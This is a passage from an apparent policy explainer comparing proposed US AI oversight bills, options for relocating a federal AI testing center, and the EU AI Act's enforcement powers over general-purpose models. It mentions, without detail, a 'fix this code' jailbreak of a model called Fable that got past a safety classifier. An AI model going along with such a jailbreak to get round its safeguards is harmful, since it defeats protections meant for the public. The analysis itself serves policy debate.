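| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private auditors licensed by the Center | The audit scheme gives it no such power | Require developers to have an auditor |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations under a new regulator | By blocking a dangerous model | Set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new regulator | By withholding approval before release | Leave stronger state laws in place |
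| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking a dangerous model | Allow limits on how fast capabilities grow; make developers liable for some harm |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators who need no license | By showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Override some state laws |

The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's bill differ most in who has to persuade whom. Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before June 9, so any argument about Fable would have happened before customers depended on it, but a slow or hostile regulator could have held the model back for months. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have had to convince a judge that "fix this code" threatened an imminent catastrophe. On the public evidence, it would have lost, and probably deserved to. But that standard could be too hard to meet when a danger builds gradually,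 such as when a model speeds up a company's own AI research and outsiders can't see by how much.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with that danger, because evaluators inside a company could see its internal models as well as those it plans to sell. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and companies could develop and replace several generations of models in that time.

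None of these proposals was law in early December. Passing one would not by itself stop a secretary from sending another is-informed letter, so Congress would have to say whether export controls may still be used to recall a model.

### Moving the Center

Some lawmakers want to move the Center out of NIST, perhaps to the Energy, War or State department, whether or not it becomes a regulator. Transformer reported that the argument for leaving the Commerce Department altogether is that the department's main mission, economic growth, can conflict with testing American products for danger.

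Making the Center a separate office inside the department would raise its rank and perhaps its budget, but it would still answer to the secretary who sent the June letter. Moving it to the War Department would bring it closer to classified expertise, but also to officials who were in an open dispute with one of the companies it tests. The State Department has diplomatic expertise but few laboratories.

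The Energy Department is the most plausible of the three. It has supercomputers, and its weapons laboratories already handle the secrets needed to test AI models for nuclear risks. But it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it too would have commercial interests. The Center would also lose some of what NIST gives it, including long experience writing test methods with outsiders and a name that foreign engineers mostly trust. Transformer did not expect the Center to move soon.

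### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has put testing and enforcement in one place. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. (An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which are a separate part of the law.)

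The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but the duties still apply to any model with systemic risk that it offers in Europe. Meta has no obligations to the Center in the United States.

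The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access through the developer's servers or to the source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard first and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

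If these powers had applied in June, the Commission could have asked Anthropic for its test results on Fable, tried the "fix this code" trick itself and then demanded a better classifier. This would certainly have taken longer than 90 minutes, and the delay could have done harm if the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, but Anthropic would have known what it was accused of.

European law doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, so a developer can release a model and dispute any objections afterward. The EU AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. An American developer could largely avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own research or by not offering the model in Europe.
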